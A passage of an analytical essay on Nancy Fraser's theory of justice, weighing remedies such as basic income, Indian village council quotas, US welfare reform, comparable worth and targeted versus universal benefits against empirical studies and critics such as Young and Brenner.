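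Fraser concludes in favor of socialism in the economy and deconstruction in the culture. She adds that separate affirmative measures for overlapping groups would accumulate and conflict, whereas deeper changes could help many groups at once and make coalitions easier to build. She defends the same combination in a later short essay, *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*.

Fraser concedes that this programme is far removed from the current interests and identities of most women and people of colour, and says that people would have to be "weaned" from them. Better presentation alone would not solve this problem. For example, an aide might be proud of her patience with dying people and want two dollars more an hour. Fraser's programme would instead give her a new economy and gradually dissolve the femininity she is proud of.

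Young found Fraser's picture of politics "eerily empty of action" and did not know what deconstruction would require of an activist. She thought union drives, shelters for battered women and campaigns for indigenous fishing rights transform little on their own but can be deeply subversive when activists link them. Fraser replied that Young had given no good reason to expect affirmative recognition to lead to a transformed economy. Neither had much evidence about how one kind of reform leads to another.

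### Modest reforms that open the way to larger ones

In her 2003 book with Honneth, Fraser looked for a way between correcting outcomes and changing structures, and found it in Gorz's idea of reforms that shift power. Gorz developed the idea in the 1960s to get past the left's old quarrel over reform and revolution, according to Jacobin's *Die nicht-reformistischen Reformen von André Gorz* (2021). Fraser writes that nonreformist reform "combines the practicability of affirmation with the radical thrust of transformation" (quoted in Blunden).

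Her example is an unconditional basic income, which *Debating Basic Income* (2017) defines as a monthly cash payment to each member of society, whatever other income they have. The measure seems affirmative because it redistributes money without changing who owns firms. But if the payment were enough to live on, it would also shift the balance of power between employers and workers. The aides could refuse split shifts, and their agency would have to offer better terms to keep them. Workers with less to fear from losing a job could organise more easily and ask for more, perhaps including a say in how the agency runs.

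Fraser warns, however, that in an economy with weak unions and few public services, a basic income could subsidize employers who pay badly. It could also encourage women to leave paid work and do more of the caring, unless it came with good public childcare and equal pay for work of comparable worth. In a similar example that Blunden reports from the book, more part-time jobs may help mothers return to work under a social-democratic government but may trap them in insecure, badly paid work under a neoliberal one.

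Feminist theorists disagree about basic income for this reason. *Universal Basic Income and Divergent Theories of Gender Justice* traces the disagreement to unstated assumptions about whether society should pay for care and who should provide it. *Debating Basic Income* calls the empirical debate about basic income's likely effects on wages, employment and gender "decidedly unresolved".

Fraser can use the idea of nonreformist reform to answer the charge that her programme is too remote, but it somewhat weakens her distinction between affirmative and transformative measures. If the same measure can be affirmative in one country and transformative in another, nobody can classify it just by reading the bill. Anyone who calls a reform "nonreformist" is predicting what it will make possible. Almost any reform could be described that way unless reformers make the prediction testable by naming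 the next step in advance, for instance that aides will turn down the worst shifts and that pay for those shifts will then rise.

Gorz's idea has become popular. Waging Nonviolence (2021) reports that democratic socialists in the United States have used it to defend the Green New Deal and Medicare for All, and that The Red Nation, a group of indigenous organisers, built it into its manifesto. The mechanism is unusually clear for Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, because employees who keep their insurance when they leave a job have less to fear from leaving.

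### Reserved posts in Indian villages

India has come close to running an experiment on part of Fraser's prediction about affirmative remedies. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 reserves at least a third of the posts of village council head for women. The head oversees roads, water and public buildings and helps decide who receives government benefits. The quota is an affirmative remedy in Fraser's sense because it changes who holds the post, but not the post itself or who does the housework. In each election the authorities choose at random which councils must elect a woman as head, so researchers can attribute later differences between those councils and the others to the quota.

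Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, studied the results in the state of West Bengal. They surveyed 495 villages under 165 councils in 2006 and 2007, according to *Perceptions of Female Leaders in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. By then, a council could have had a reserved post once, twice or not at all. They questioned 6,642 men and 6,568 women. Villagers rated their own council head and said on a ten-point scale how they felt about male and female leaders in general. They also judged a hypothetical leader from a description or a recorded speech, which was identical except for whether the leader was a man or a woman.

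Fraser predicts that people will come to see the beneficiaries as deficient. In West Bengal, villagers did so only at first. They rated the first woman to hold a post reserved for women below the mostly male heads of councils that had never had a quota, but this gap disappeared after a second reservation. Men in villages that had experienced a quota even rated a hypothetical woman above an otherwise identical man.

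She also predicts resentment, and the results here are closer to her prediction. In villages without a quota, men rated male leaders 1.45 points higher than female leaders, and women rated male leaders 0.56 points higher. Quotas did not reduce this preference and, if anything, strengthened it, even though villagers came to think better of women's ability to govern.

They voted more on their judgement of ability than on their taste. When the post was open to both sexes, women won it in about 10 per cent of villages with no earlier quota, 13 per cent of those with one and 17 per cent of those with two. Only the difference after two quotas was statistically significant. J-PAL adds that in the 2008 election women made up 10.7 per cent of the members elected, as distinct from the heads, in councils with two earlier quotas and 4.9 per cent elsewhere. In these villages, correcting an outcome had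 begun to change the process behind it, as a nonreformist reform is meant to do.

*The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026), a later and larger study, is less encouraging. It followed more than 25,000 councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh through four elections over sixteen years, and tested whether a woman was more likely to win an open post if the same post had been reserved at the previous election. The effect was zero or negative in Rajasthan and between 1 and 4 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh, where women otherwise won 15 to 19 per cent of open posts. The samples were big enough to detect quite small effects, and successive quotas did not reinforce one another. The Uttar Pradesh figures are close to the three-point difference after a single quota in West Bengal, so Rajasthan differs more from the West Bengal result. An earlier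 study of city wards in Mumbai had found a lasting gain of 15 points or more.

To find out why, they telephoned about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan. When the post was reserved for a woman, a male relative answered 85 per cent of the calls, and only 9 per cent reached the woman herself. For open posts, 76 per cent of calls reached the head. Villagers who always deal with the husband learn nothing about whether his wife can govern, and she gains none of the experience or reputation that might win her the next election. In the city of Jaipur, nearly 32 per cent of calls to women in reserved posts reached them, which may help explain why quotas have had more lasting effects in cities. The women who won reserved posts in Rajasthan also started with fewer advantages. Only 12 per cent were graduates, compared with 24 per cent of those who won open posts.

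Who answers the telephone is an imperfect sign of who makes the decisions. Seminar's *Are husbands the problem?* reports interviews in more than 360 villages in another state, Maharashtra. There, 66 per cent of women council heads said that they made most of the decisions about council business themselves, rather than someone else in the household, as did 87 per cent of male heads. An elected woman has a reason to tell an interviewer that she is in charge, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, rule by husbands looks common but far from universal. Chauchard, Brule and Heinze conclude in an overview of the Indian reforms that sustained exposure to them changed attitudes, behaviour and institutions around gender and caste.

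The Rajasthan results support Fraser's claim that a remedy has to be repeated if it leaves the underlying structure unchanged. Men kept their authority within the family, and once the quota no longer applied, women were no more likely to win than before. This isn't backlash, because voters who return to electing men at the usual rate may not resent women.

The improvement in how villagers rated women may well not carry over to economic aid, because the quota had three protections that aid for the poor lacks. A council head works in full view of the people who doubt her and can prove them wrong, whereas a family on benefits gets no comparable chance. A reserved post adds nothing visible to anyone's tax bill. And because villages are chosen for the quota at random, no one can take it as a sign that the women of one village are needier than those of the next. The growing preference for male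 leaders appeared even under these favourable conditions, so it gives Fraser some support.

These studies also did not compare quotas with a transformative remedy, so they do not test Fraser's claim that restructuring would cause less resentment than repeated correction. She reasons that nobody would seem to be getting special favours. But people can also resent losing an advantage. A transformative remedy in Rajasthan would require husbands to do half the cooking, and it is hard to believe they would resent this less than a reserved post on the village council.

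## Checking what a remedy does to the other dimension

A remedy can work as intended and still harm people in a way that nobody was watching for. In the Tanner Lectures, Fraser therefore says that reformers must check how an economic reform will affect people's standing and how a cultural reform will affect their money and time. This rule applies whether the reform corrects outcomes or changes structures.

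A welfare law describes people as well as paying them, because it has to state who qualifies and why. It may divide the population into "taxpayers" and "welfare mothers", or rank earning a wage above raising a child. Cultural reforms likewise affect which jobs people can take and whom they can turn to for support. A gain in one dimension doesn't automatically bring a gain in the other. Fraser's example is the Black middle class in the United States, whose higher incomes did not protect their standing during the backlash against affirmative action. In *Nancy Fraser’s Integrated Theory of Justice*, the sociologist Lovell (2007) stresses that, at a minimum, a reform must not make the injustice worse.

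Fraser condenses the rule into two slogans, "no redistribution without recognition" and "no recognition without redistribution". The slogans are stricter than the rule. Under the rule, someone who checks a rise in the state pension and finds that it stigmatises nobody does not also need to campaign for respect.

### How American welfare lost its support

Fraser's main example is Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the programme that most Americans meant by "welfare". Congress created it in 1935, and by the 1990s most of the families on it were single mothers and their children. The federal government shared the cost, but each state set its own benefit levels. In January 1996 a family of three with no other income could get at most $120 a month in Mississippi and $923 in Alaska. The federal poverty guideline for a family of that size was about $1,080 a month in most of the country.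 Even with food stamps, the family remained poor in almost every state.

This modest help came with a heavy loss of standing for claimants. Fraser describes how politicians and the press portrayed them as uniquely "dependent" and sexually irresponsible, both "children having children" and adults who ought to be at work. She also finds a racist subtext, which good evidence supports. Gilens (1996), in *Race and Poverty in America*, counted the poor people pictured in three American news magazines from 1988 to 1992. Black people made up 62 per cent of those pictured, but only 29 per cent of poor Americans.

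The structure of the American welfare state contributed to the stigma of welfare, because social insurance favours people with unbroken full-time careers. A mother who had spent years raising children had to apply for public assistance instead, prove that she was poor and accept intrusive conditions. Fraser argues that separating the two programmes implied that raising children isn't work. The stigma also harmed women economically even if they never claimed, because the fear of becoming a "welfare mother" kept some of them with partners or bosses they would otherwise have left.

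Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, used long interviews with 50 people to compare AFDC clients with people on disability insurance. AFDC clients had mostly concluded that complaining to the agency was useless or risky, and they expected the rest of government to treat them the same way. People on disability insurance were more confident that officials would listen. The sample is small and the two groups differed in other respects, but the finding bears on participatory parity because AFDC gave mothers some of the resources they needed to have a voice, while their experience with the agency discouraged them from using it.

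In August 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a law that abolished AFDC and gave states until July 1997 to switch to its successor. Under the old law, any family that met its state's criteria had a right to the benefit. The new law gave states fixed grants, required most recipients to work and limited federally funded aid to five years in a lifetime. Fraser writes that "welfare reform", which had once meant abolishing poverty, now meant abolishing entitlement.

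Fraser thinks AFDC looked like "getting something for nothing" because the culture puts little value on women's care. Zurn puts more weight on economic causes. Single mothers lacked affordable childcare, work requirements kept them out of training, and there were too few jobs. The "welfare queen" image arose as a by-product and helped people justify leaving these women in that position.

A comparison between AFDC and another benefit favours Fraser's explanation, at least for the loss of political support. In 1993 Congress greatly enlarged the Earned Income Tax Credit, which also went only to people on lower incomes, many of them single mothers, but required claimants to have earnings. Three years later Congress abolished AFDC, most of whose claimants had no earnings. Aid limited to the poor can evidently survive in the United States if voters think of the recipients as workers. This supports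 Fraser's diagnosis of the culture but weakens her warning against targeting as such.

Fraser's remedy is to combine welfare reform with a struggle to get people to value caregiving more. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who commented on the lectures at Stanford, pointed out that this conflicts with the liberal idea that a state should stay neutral between ways of life. Fraser agreed, and answered that justice should prevail over neutrality where they conflict, but she left open whether governments or social movements are better at changing a culture.

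Fraser's rule needs a qualification that she doesn't supply. She says one should oppose reforms that create "stigmatized classes of needy people". Taken literally, this would have required a legislator to vote against AFDC even if the only alternative was no aid at all. A mother in Mississippi whose neighbours would have held her in contempt either way was better off with the $120. The rule works well for choosing between two ways of delivering the same help, but it doesn't settle how much social standing is worth giving up for a given amount of money.

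### When respect costs money

Cultural reforms can backfire in the same way. In her 2007 essay, Fraser mentions campaigns against female genital cutting that leave women "unmarriageable" in their communities without giving them another means of support. Efforts to suppress prostitution to raise women's status may take away the income of the women who depend on it.

Her third example, no-fault divorce, is less well supported. Weitzman (1985), in *The Divorce Revolution*, reported that women's standard of living fell by 73 per cent in the year after a divorce. Peterson (1996) reanalysed the same data and found a fall of 27 per cent. Fraser acknowledges that the figure is disputed but says there is little doubt that some losses occurred. But even the lower figure compares women before and after divorce, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the no-fault law. Women lost income under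 the old rules as well.

Conflicts of this kind have divided feminists for a century, partly because they wanted different kinds of recognition. *Universalist* recognition treats members of a group as persons like any others. It is the remedy when others attribute too much difference to them, as when an employer assumes that any woman will put her family first. *Differentialist* recognition takes account of something distinctive about the group. It is the remedy when institutions ignore that difference, as when an employer's sick-pay rules make no provision for childbirth. Fraser calls the first harm overfeminisation and the second underfeminisation, terms she takes from the historian Denise Riley. Many women suffer both, and the remedy for one can aggravate the other.

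In the early twentieth century, American states passed protective labour laws that limited the hours women could work, or barred them from night work and certain occupations. Supporters wanted differentialist recognition of women as women, to protect them from exploitation. Opponents wanted universalist recognition of women as persons and citizens who could make their own contracts.

Each position had economic costs. Protective laws kept some women out of better-paid jobs. Michigan, for example, barred women from tending bar in its larger cities unless a husband or father owned the place, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948. Women could still serve drinks at the tables, for less money. On the universalist side, as reformers dismantled coverture, the old doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's but also obliged him to support her, some women lost that claim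 to support at a time when most still needed it.

The same split reappeared among feminists in the 1980s over pregnancy leave. California required employers to give women up to four months of unpaid leave if pregnancy left them unable to work, and to take them back afterwards. Employers had no such duty towards workers with other disabilities. A Los Angeles bank challenged the law after a receptionist, Lillian Garland, had a baby and found her job gone. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987. Some feminists wanted the law to recognise that only women bear children, and refused to call pregnancy a disability. Others wanted the same leave for every worker temporarily unable to work.

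The two sides also argued about money. Supporters of special leave said that without it women could lose their jobs for a reason men never face. Opponents said it would discourage employers from hiring women of childbearing age. Fraser comments that "both sides, unfortunately, are right," but gives no evidence. Gruber (1994) provides some in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*. In the 1970s several states, and then the federal government, required employers' health insurance to cover childbirth as fully as other conditions. The wages of the workers most likely to use the benefit fell by roughly what it cost, while their employment hardly changed. If leave has similar effects, women pay for it mainly through lower wages rather than lost jobs.

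Fraser concludes that reformers should avoid two trade-offs: recognition that comes at a high material cost, and recognition that remedies one kind of disrespect by worsening another. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 comes closer to avoiding both than either side's proposal. It gives employees of larger firms up to twelve weeks off for their own serious illness, a new child or a sick relative. Women get leave for childbirth without being put in a special category, and an employer who turns away a young woman to avoid granting leave may hire a man with the same right to it. But the leave is unpaid, so a home-care aide living pay cheque to pay cheque can seldom afford to take it.

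### Three ways to divide earning and caring

Fraser's longest worked example is a thought experiment about the welfare state as a whole. Older welfare states assumed that a man earned a family wage, enough to support a wife who looked after the home. Fraser examines two feminist models that might replace it. She grants each ideal conditions, with plenty of well-paid jobs for the first and enough tax revenue for the second, so neither fails for lack of money.

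She calls the first *Universal Breadwinner* and finds it in the practice of most American feminists and liberals. It offers universalist recognition by helping women to live as male earners are supposed to live now. She expects the following chain of effects:

1. The state provides day care and elder care, and women take full-time jobs on terms comparable to men's. Poverty and exploitation among women decline.
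2. The model honours paid work and treats care as a burden that people must shed before they can earn.
3. Some of the burden stays at home. Nobody can hand over childbirth, family emergencies or much of parenting to a public service, and the services create new work for whoever has to coordinate them.
4. Men have no new incentive to share these tasks, and low regard for unpaid work gives them a reason to avoid it. Women go on doing most of it.
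5. Employers therefore still associate women with the home and see them as second-rate earners. Discrimination and lower pay return.

The second model, *Caregiver Parity*, is closer to the practice of Western European feminists and social democrats. It offers differentialist recognition, by keeping most care in the household and trying to make women's usual pattern of life cost them nothing. Here the trouble begins with money:

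1. The state pays allowances to people who care for relatives at home, and makes it easy to move between care and employment. Care gains respect as something valuable in itself.
2. A market in flexible and part-time jobs grows up to suit these carers. This "mommy track" pays less than continuous careers, even for the same hours.
3. Couples do best financially if one partner stays on the better-paid track. Since men usually earn more and are less likely to choose the other track, that partner is usually the man.
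4. People come to see one track as male and the other as female, and employers discriminate even against women on the first.
5. Care remains badly paid and associated with women, so it never gains equal dignity with earning.

In both models, a failure in one dimension causes a failure in the other, which then makes the first one worse. Fraser cites the experience of the communist countries for the first chain and the Nordic countries for the second, but she gives no figures. Each step is a prediction, and some are stronger than others. The fourth step in the first chain assumes that men's behaviour follows from what the culture honours. But a father whose wife works full time may collect the children because nobody else can. Time-use surveys in many rich countries show men doing more at home than they did in the 1960s, though still less than women. So Universal Breadwinner may bring slow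 and incomplete progress rather than a return to the starting point.

The lectures don't name the third model, but Zurn (2004), in *Group Balkanization or Societal Homogenization*, uses Fraser's later name for it, *Universal Caregiver*. Most women already combine earning and caring, with great strain. Fraser would make this combination the norm for everyone and redesign jobs and services to remove the strain. Employers would have to assume that any worker, male or female, has someone to look after. The model takes a "difference" that had marked women out and makes it universal, so it is neither universalist nor differentialist in the usual sense. It also changes the division of labour instead of distributing jobs or allowances within the existing one.

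Fraser concedes that the model isn't neutral towards people with conservative views of the family, and calls it utopian, but she thinks it can guide transitional reforms. Sweden tried one in 1995, reserving a month of paid parental leave for each parent, so a couple lost the father's month if he didn't take it. Ekberg, Eriksson and Friebel (2013), in *Parental Leave*, compared parents of children born just before and just after the change. Fathers took considerably more leave under the new rule. But they didn't take a larger share of the days off parents later needed to care for sick children, so the reform did not visibly change who did the caring afterwards.

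### Paying equally for jobs of equal value

Fraser gives comparable worth as an example of a single measure that serves both dimensions. It requires employers to pay equally for different jobs of equal value. Evaluators score jobs for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions. If the jobs of home-care aides score as high as those of the men who maintain the council's vehicles, the aides must earn as much.

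Comparable worth challenges the belief that care takes little skill by correcting the pay scale, where that belief does its damage. A law against discrimination can't do this, because it compares women with men in the same job, and the larger problem is that women are concentrated in badly paid occupations. Praise for patience and tact doesn't do it either if those qualities still earn a low wage.

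New Zealand applied pay equity to care workers. Kristine Bartlett, who worked in a home for the elderly, argued in court that her pay was low because women did the work. Her case led in 2017 to a settlement worth about NZ$2 billion over five years, which raised the pay of some 55,000 care and support workers by between 15 and 50 per cent. The gain depended on continued political support, and in 2025 a new government made such claims harder to bring and cancelled 33 that were under way. Results elsewhere have been weaker. Ontario extended pay equity to private firms in the early 1990s, but many smaller firms did not comply, and Baker and Fortin (2004), in *Comparable Worth in a Decentralized Labour Market*, found little effect on the wages of women in female-dominated jobs.

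Fraser calls this approach "necessarily transformative", which seems too strong. A new score for care work changes what aides earn, but it doesn't change unpaid care. It could lead to larger changes if better pay drew men into the occupation, an effect Blunden lists among its advantages.

### Two guides for designing reforms

In her half of the 2003 book with Honneth, Fraser offers two guides for designing reforms, and Blunden summarises both. By then, as Zurn observes, she no longer recommended one kind of remedy for every group, so the guides help people judge particular cases.

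*Cross-redressing* means using a measure from one dimension against an injustice in the other. Higher wages for women, for example, make it easier to leave a violent husband, and husbands who know this may be less violent. Aizer (2010), in *The Gender Wage Gap and Domestic Violence*, tested this idea in California using changes in demand for the kinds of work that women and men usually do. She found that violence against women declined as their potential wages rose relative to men's. In the other direction, a law that protects gay employees from dismissal raises their standing and also secures their incomes.

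*Boundary awareness* means watching whether a reform hardens or blurs the lines between groups. In an example of Zurn's, a government that closed the pay gap between women and men by sending women a cheque would mark women as a group that needs subsidies. Comparable worth might move as much money, but it raises pay for the job, so a male aide benefits too. Boundary awareness doesn't mean that reforms should always blur these lines, since observant Jews who ask for a different election day need officials to notice a difference.

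The two guides work well together on welfare. Universal benefits avoid stigma, and Fraser suggests they also give people a common material way of life and so reduce the incentive to maintain racial boundaries. Means tests also require officials to check claims, and those officials may treat claimants as suspects, as the Dutch tax authority did when it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

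### Does aid for the poor undermine itself?

Targeted aid may give the poor less than a universal system would if it loses public support. The Swedish sociologists Korpi and Palme (1998) gave this argument its classic form in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*. Giving the whole budget to the poor would help them most if its size were fixed, but its size depends on what voters will support. Middle-class voters who pay for benefits and receive none will keep the budget small. If they get good pensions and sick pay from the same system, they will support a large one, and the poor will gain even though richer people receive as much or more.

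Korpi and Palme tested this with household income surveys from eleven rich countries, mostly from the mid-1980s. They measured how far cash benefits were concentrated on people with low incomes, and how much taxes and benefits together reduced inequality. Countries that targeted benefits more, such as Australia and the United States, generally had smaller budgets and reduced inequality less than countries such as Sweden. But eleven countries is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the design of their benefits.

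Later researchers got mixed results.

| Study | Countries and measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy (2011), *Progress for the Poor* | Nearly the same countries, with data up to the mid-2000s | The link between targeting and weaker redistribution had faded |
| Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013), *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* | A wider set of countries, data sources and methods | The link was very weak; targeting tended to go with more redistribution, above all where spending was high |
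| Brady and Bostic (2015), *Paradoxes of Social Policy* | Rich democracies and a broader sample including developing countries; poverty and attitudes | Targeting did not go with higher poverty or smaller budgets, but it did go with less public support for redistribution |
| Jacques and Noël (2018), *The Case for Welfare State Universalism* | 20 rich countries, 2000–2011; an index of how benefits are designed | Universal systems still did more to reduce inequality and poverty |

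Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because Korpi and Palme looked at where the money went, which depends on who is poor as well as on the rules. A flat pension for every old person looks targeted in a country where the old are poor, although nobody has to pass a means test. Jacques and Noël measured the rules themselves and found the paradox again. Their study is therefore the better test of Fraser's claim, which concerns programmes that single people out. Brady and Bostic's finding on attitudes also fits her account, since it suggests that targeting reduces goodwill towards the poor somewhat. Yet governments do not always respond to that loss of goodwill by cutting the budget.

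None of these studies measured the standing of claimants, and a universal benefit may not secure it. In 2021 the United States temporarily paid families up to $300 a month per child, whether or not the parents had earnings. On the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after Congress let the payments lapse. Although nearly all families with children had received the payments, Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed to continue them, wanted parents to have a job to qualify.

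## Finding out whether recognition politics crowds out redistribution

A remedy can pass every check for stigma and cost and still draw effort away from other demands. Suppose the home-care aides' union spends a year persuading the city to stop classing their work as unskilled, and meanwhile lets its wage claim lapse. Many critics think the left as a whole has done something like this since the 1970s. Their complaint often runs together three claims:

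- *Incompatibility*: demands for redistribution and for recognition conflict in logic, so nobody can consistently make both.
- *Displacement*: movements could have made both demands but gave up the economic ones for the cultural ones.
- *Erosion*: when governments recognise minorities, voters become less willing to pay for the welfare state.

Incompatibility is the easiest to deal with. A government can send every household the same payment and let Sikh police officers wear turbans without either measure hindering the other. Fraser's 1995 dilemma came close to claiming that such aims conflict in general. Banting and Kymlicka (2006), in *Immigration, Multiculturalism, and the Welfare State*, object that it isn't clear why making people's economic circumstances more alike should conflict with recognising their different cultures. Fraser had already dropped the general dilemma in the lectures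 they cite, but they are right that any conflict has to come from how activists and voters behave, which researchers can investigate.

### Rorty's and Gitlin's charge

The American philosopher Richard Rorty gave the complaint its best-known form in *Achieving Our Country* (1998). He thought an older left of trade unionists and reformers had given way to a "cultural left", based in universities, which thought more about stigma than money. Rorty credited this cultural left with making Americans much less cruel to women, gay people and Black people. But economic inequality grew over the same decades, and he complained that nobody was setting up programmes in "trailer-park studies". He wrote that the American left seemed unable to "handle more than one initiative at a time". He was accusing it of letting one cause displace the other, when a better organised left could have handled both.

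Banting and Kymlicka (2005), in *Les politiques de multiculturalisme nuisent-elles à l’État-providence ?*, retell an example from Todd Gitlin, a sociologist who had led the main radical student organisation of the 1960s. It comes from his chapter "Marching on the English Department While the Right Took the White House". Left-wing students at the University of California, Los Angeles, fought for more minority professors and a more diverse curriculum, but largely ignored state budget cuts that made it harder for minority students to get to the university.

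The story doesn't show what the students would have done otherwise. Banting and Kymlicka point out that Gitlin assumes a fixed amount of political energy, so that time spent on one cause is taken from another. But students who win one campaign may learn that protest works and join the next. The political philosopher Brian Barry, who made a similar charge, conceded that the left had lost hope of achieving economic equality before multiculturalism became prominent.

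### Fraser's version

In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser agrees that claims for recognition were displacing claims for redistribution. She blames the view of recognition as the repair of a damaged identity, which she says also leads people to treat group identities as fixed.

Fraser thinks recognition politics crowds out redistribution in two ways. Some activists ignore economics because they see injustice as a matter of demeaning images and words, separate from the institutions that act on them. They might protest against a film that mocks care workers but ignore what those workers are paid. Others, the culturalists, know that care workers are poor but expect their wages to rise once people respect care work. Fraser rejects culturalism, so she expects a campaign for respect alone to leave much of the inequality in place.

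Fraser gives other reasons why egalitarian demands had weakened. Advocates of free markets had spent years attacking equality, nobody had a credible model of socialism, and many people doubted that social democracy could survive globalisation. These reasons weaken the charge of displacement because, if they are correct, economic demands would have declined even if nobody had asked for recognition.

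In her 2007 essay applying the argument to feminism, Fraser wrote only that struggles for recognition "may be serving" to displace struggles for redistribution. *Feminism, Capitalism and the Cunning of History* (Fraser, 2009) makes a stronger claim. She argues that feminists of the late 1960s and 1970s criticised economic, cultural and political injustice together, as parts of one capitalist system, but that the three criticisms later became separate and people used some of them to justify a new, less regulated capitalism. She takes this explanation from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello, who hold that capitalism periodically regains its appeal by absorbing criticisms of it.

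Her main example is the family wage, an ideal that feminists had attacked. Employers then drew large numbers of women into paid work while wages and job security declined, and most households came to need two earners. In *Second-Wave Feminism and the ‘New Spirit of Capitalism’* (2016), an extract from the same argument, Fraser says feminists' criticism gave this change "a higher meaning and a moral point". Feminists had also criticised the demeaning rules of American welfare, and Bill Clinton then used their criticism to argue for ending the entitlement.

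This differs from the argument of 2000, because activists could have unintentionally made low-paid work look like liberation even if they never stopped demanding better wages. But Fraser offers it as a hypothesis, and much of her evidence is that feminism and free-market policy flourished at the same time. American women had been moving into paid work since well before either did. The share of women aged 16 and over who had a job or were looking for one rose from about 34 per cent in 1950 to about 43 per cent in 1970. Mainstream feminists may also never have set out to replace capitalism, in which case they didn't give up that aim for the sake of recognition. The National Organization for Women, which became the largest American feminist group, mostly sought equal treatment in law and employment from its beginnings in 1966.

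### Progressive neoliberalism

After Donald Trump's election in 2016, Fraser extended the argument from movements to parties. In *The End of Progressive Neoliberalism* (Dissent, January 2017), she argued that the Democrats had combined a liberal politics of recognition with neoliberalism, the policy of freeing markets from state control through deregulation, privatisation and free trade. She argued that voters in declining industrial towns rejected the two together, having lost their jobs and then heard progressives call them culturally backward.

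Fraser gave the full theory later that year in *From Progressive Neoliberalism to Trump—and Beyond*, published in *American Affairs*. It starts from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used "hegemony" for the process by which a ruling class makes its outlook the common sense of a whole society. To do this, the class needs a bloc, an alliance of different social groups. Fraser adds that each bloc needs a view of who should get what and a view of who deserves respect, so she can sort American politics by both.

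| Bloc | Distribution | Recognition | Fraser's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive neoliberalism | Free trade, deregulated finance, weaker unions | Diversity, and advancement for talented women and minorities | Clinton's Democrats, with allies in Wall Street, Silicon Valley and Hollywood |
| Reactionary neoliberalism | Much the same | Anti-immigrant, ethnonational and pro-Christian | The Republican Party before Trump |
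| Reactionary populism | Large public works, protection for industry | Openly hostile to immigrants and minorities | Trump's 2016 campaign |
| Progressive populism | Medicare for All, free college tuition, breaking up big banks | Inclusive, with criminal justice reform and LGBTQ rights | Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign |
| Hyper-reactionary neoliberalism | Tax cuts for the rich, little public investment | More hostile than in the campaign | Trump's first year in office |

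Before 2016, on this account, Americans could choose between multiculturalism and ethnonationalism, but they got much the same economic policy either way. The recognition on offer also did little for people at the bottom. American Affairs describes it as meritocratic because it helped talented members of disadvantaged groups reach positions like those of straight white men of their own class.

The map is also evidence against the idea that recognition as such crowds out redistribution. The same economic policy appears with opposite kinds of recognition, and Sanders combined inclusive recognition with an egalitarian economic programme. In Hamade and Fraser's *A new leftist narrative is required*, an interviewer asked whether the left had been "too much pink, too little red". Fraser answered that the problem was the separation of feminism, gay rights and racial equality from the struggle for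 social justice, not those struggles themselves. She wants a progressive populist bloc to fight racism through institutions rather than by scolding individuals. For instance, lenders had targeted Black and Latino Americans with risky mortgages, and these groups suffered the highest rates of foreclosure when the loans failed.

One of Fraser's predictions has held up poorly. In 2017 she doubted that hostility to minorities without economic help would satisfy Trump's working-class voters for long. Yet he won again in 2024, and the Pew Research Center found that he carried voters without a four-year degree by 14 points, twice his margin in 2016. These voters may have seen more economic populism in him than she did, because after she wrote he imposed tariffs and renegotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

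### Brenner's objection

In *There Was No Such Thing as “Progressive Neoliberalism”* (Dissent, 2017), the socialist feminist Johanna Brenner replied to Fraser's January essay. She accepts what Fraser says about Clinton's party and about corporate feminism, but denies that corporate feminism represents the whole movement. The dominant kind in the 1970s and 1980s was what Brenner calls social-welfare feminism. Its supporters wanted equal rights as well as public childcare, paid parental leave and stipends for women who looked after relatives. To win these, they needed to defeat employers, who were just beginning an offensive against organised labour. They lost, and liberal feminists replaced them at the centre of the movement. She concludes that social-welfare feminism "was not so much coopted as it was politically marginalized".

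This is a serious objection to the displacement claim. Suppose the aides' union asks every year for higher wages and a better job title, and the city always refuses the raise but eventually grants the title. Someone who saw only the results would think the union cared more about the title. Brenner adds that mainstream feminist organisations kept defending public pensions against privatisation and campaigning for childcare, mostly without success.

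Fraser replied in the same magazine, in *Against Progressive Neoliberalism, A New Progressive Populism*, that she was explaining how finance had won consent, not blaming the movements. She argued that ideas about merit had influenced even social-welfare feminists. She later conceded in American Affairs that not all feminists and antiracists joined the bloc, but she maintains that those who did formed the largest and most visible part of their movements. Neither she nor Brenner gives numbers that would settle this. Brenner does supply some evidence for Fraser, saying that after the 1996 welfare law, advocates for single mothers adopted the language of "self-sufficiency" in the hope of getting money for education and childcare.

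The two also disagree about Trump's voters. Brenner points out that Black and Latino workers had at least as much reason to resent the Clintons, but that white workers in swing states defected. Economic anger alone therefore can't explain the result. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) supports both writers. American counties that depended on industries vulnerable to NAFTA lost many jobs after it took effect in 1994. They had historically voted Democratic, but by 2000 most of their votes for the House of Representatives went to Republicans. Among voters who favoured protection from imports, the shift was larger for white people and for those with conservative social views.

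*Compensate the Losers?* (Kuziemko, Marx and Naidu 2023) examines the party's economic programme over a longer period. Since the 1970s, Democrats have offered less of what less-educated voters wanted most, such as job guarantees, higher minimum wages, stronger unions and protection from imports. Voters' views of the parties' economic policies explain roughly half of less-educated voters' move away from the Democrats. This supports Fraser's account of what the party did about distribution, but it doesn't show that demands for recognition caused the change in its economic programme.

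### Do policies that recognise minorities weaken the welfare state?

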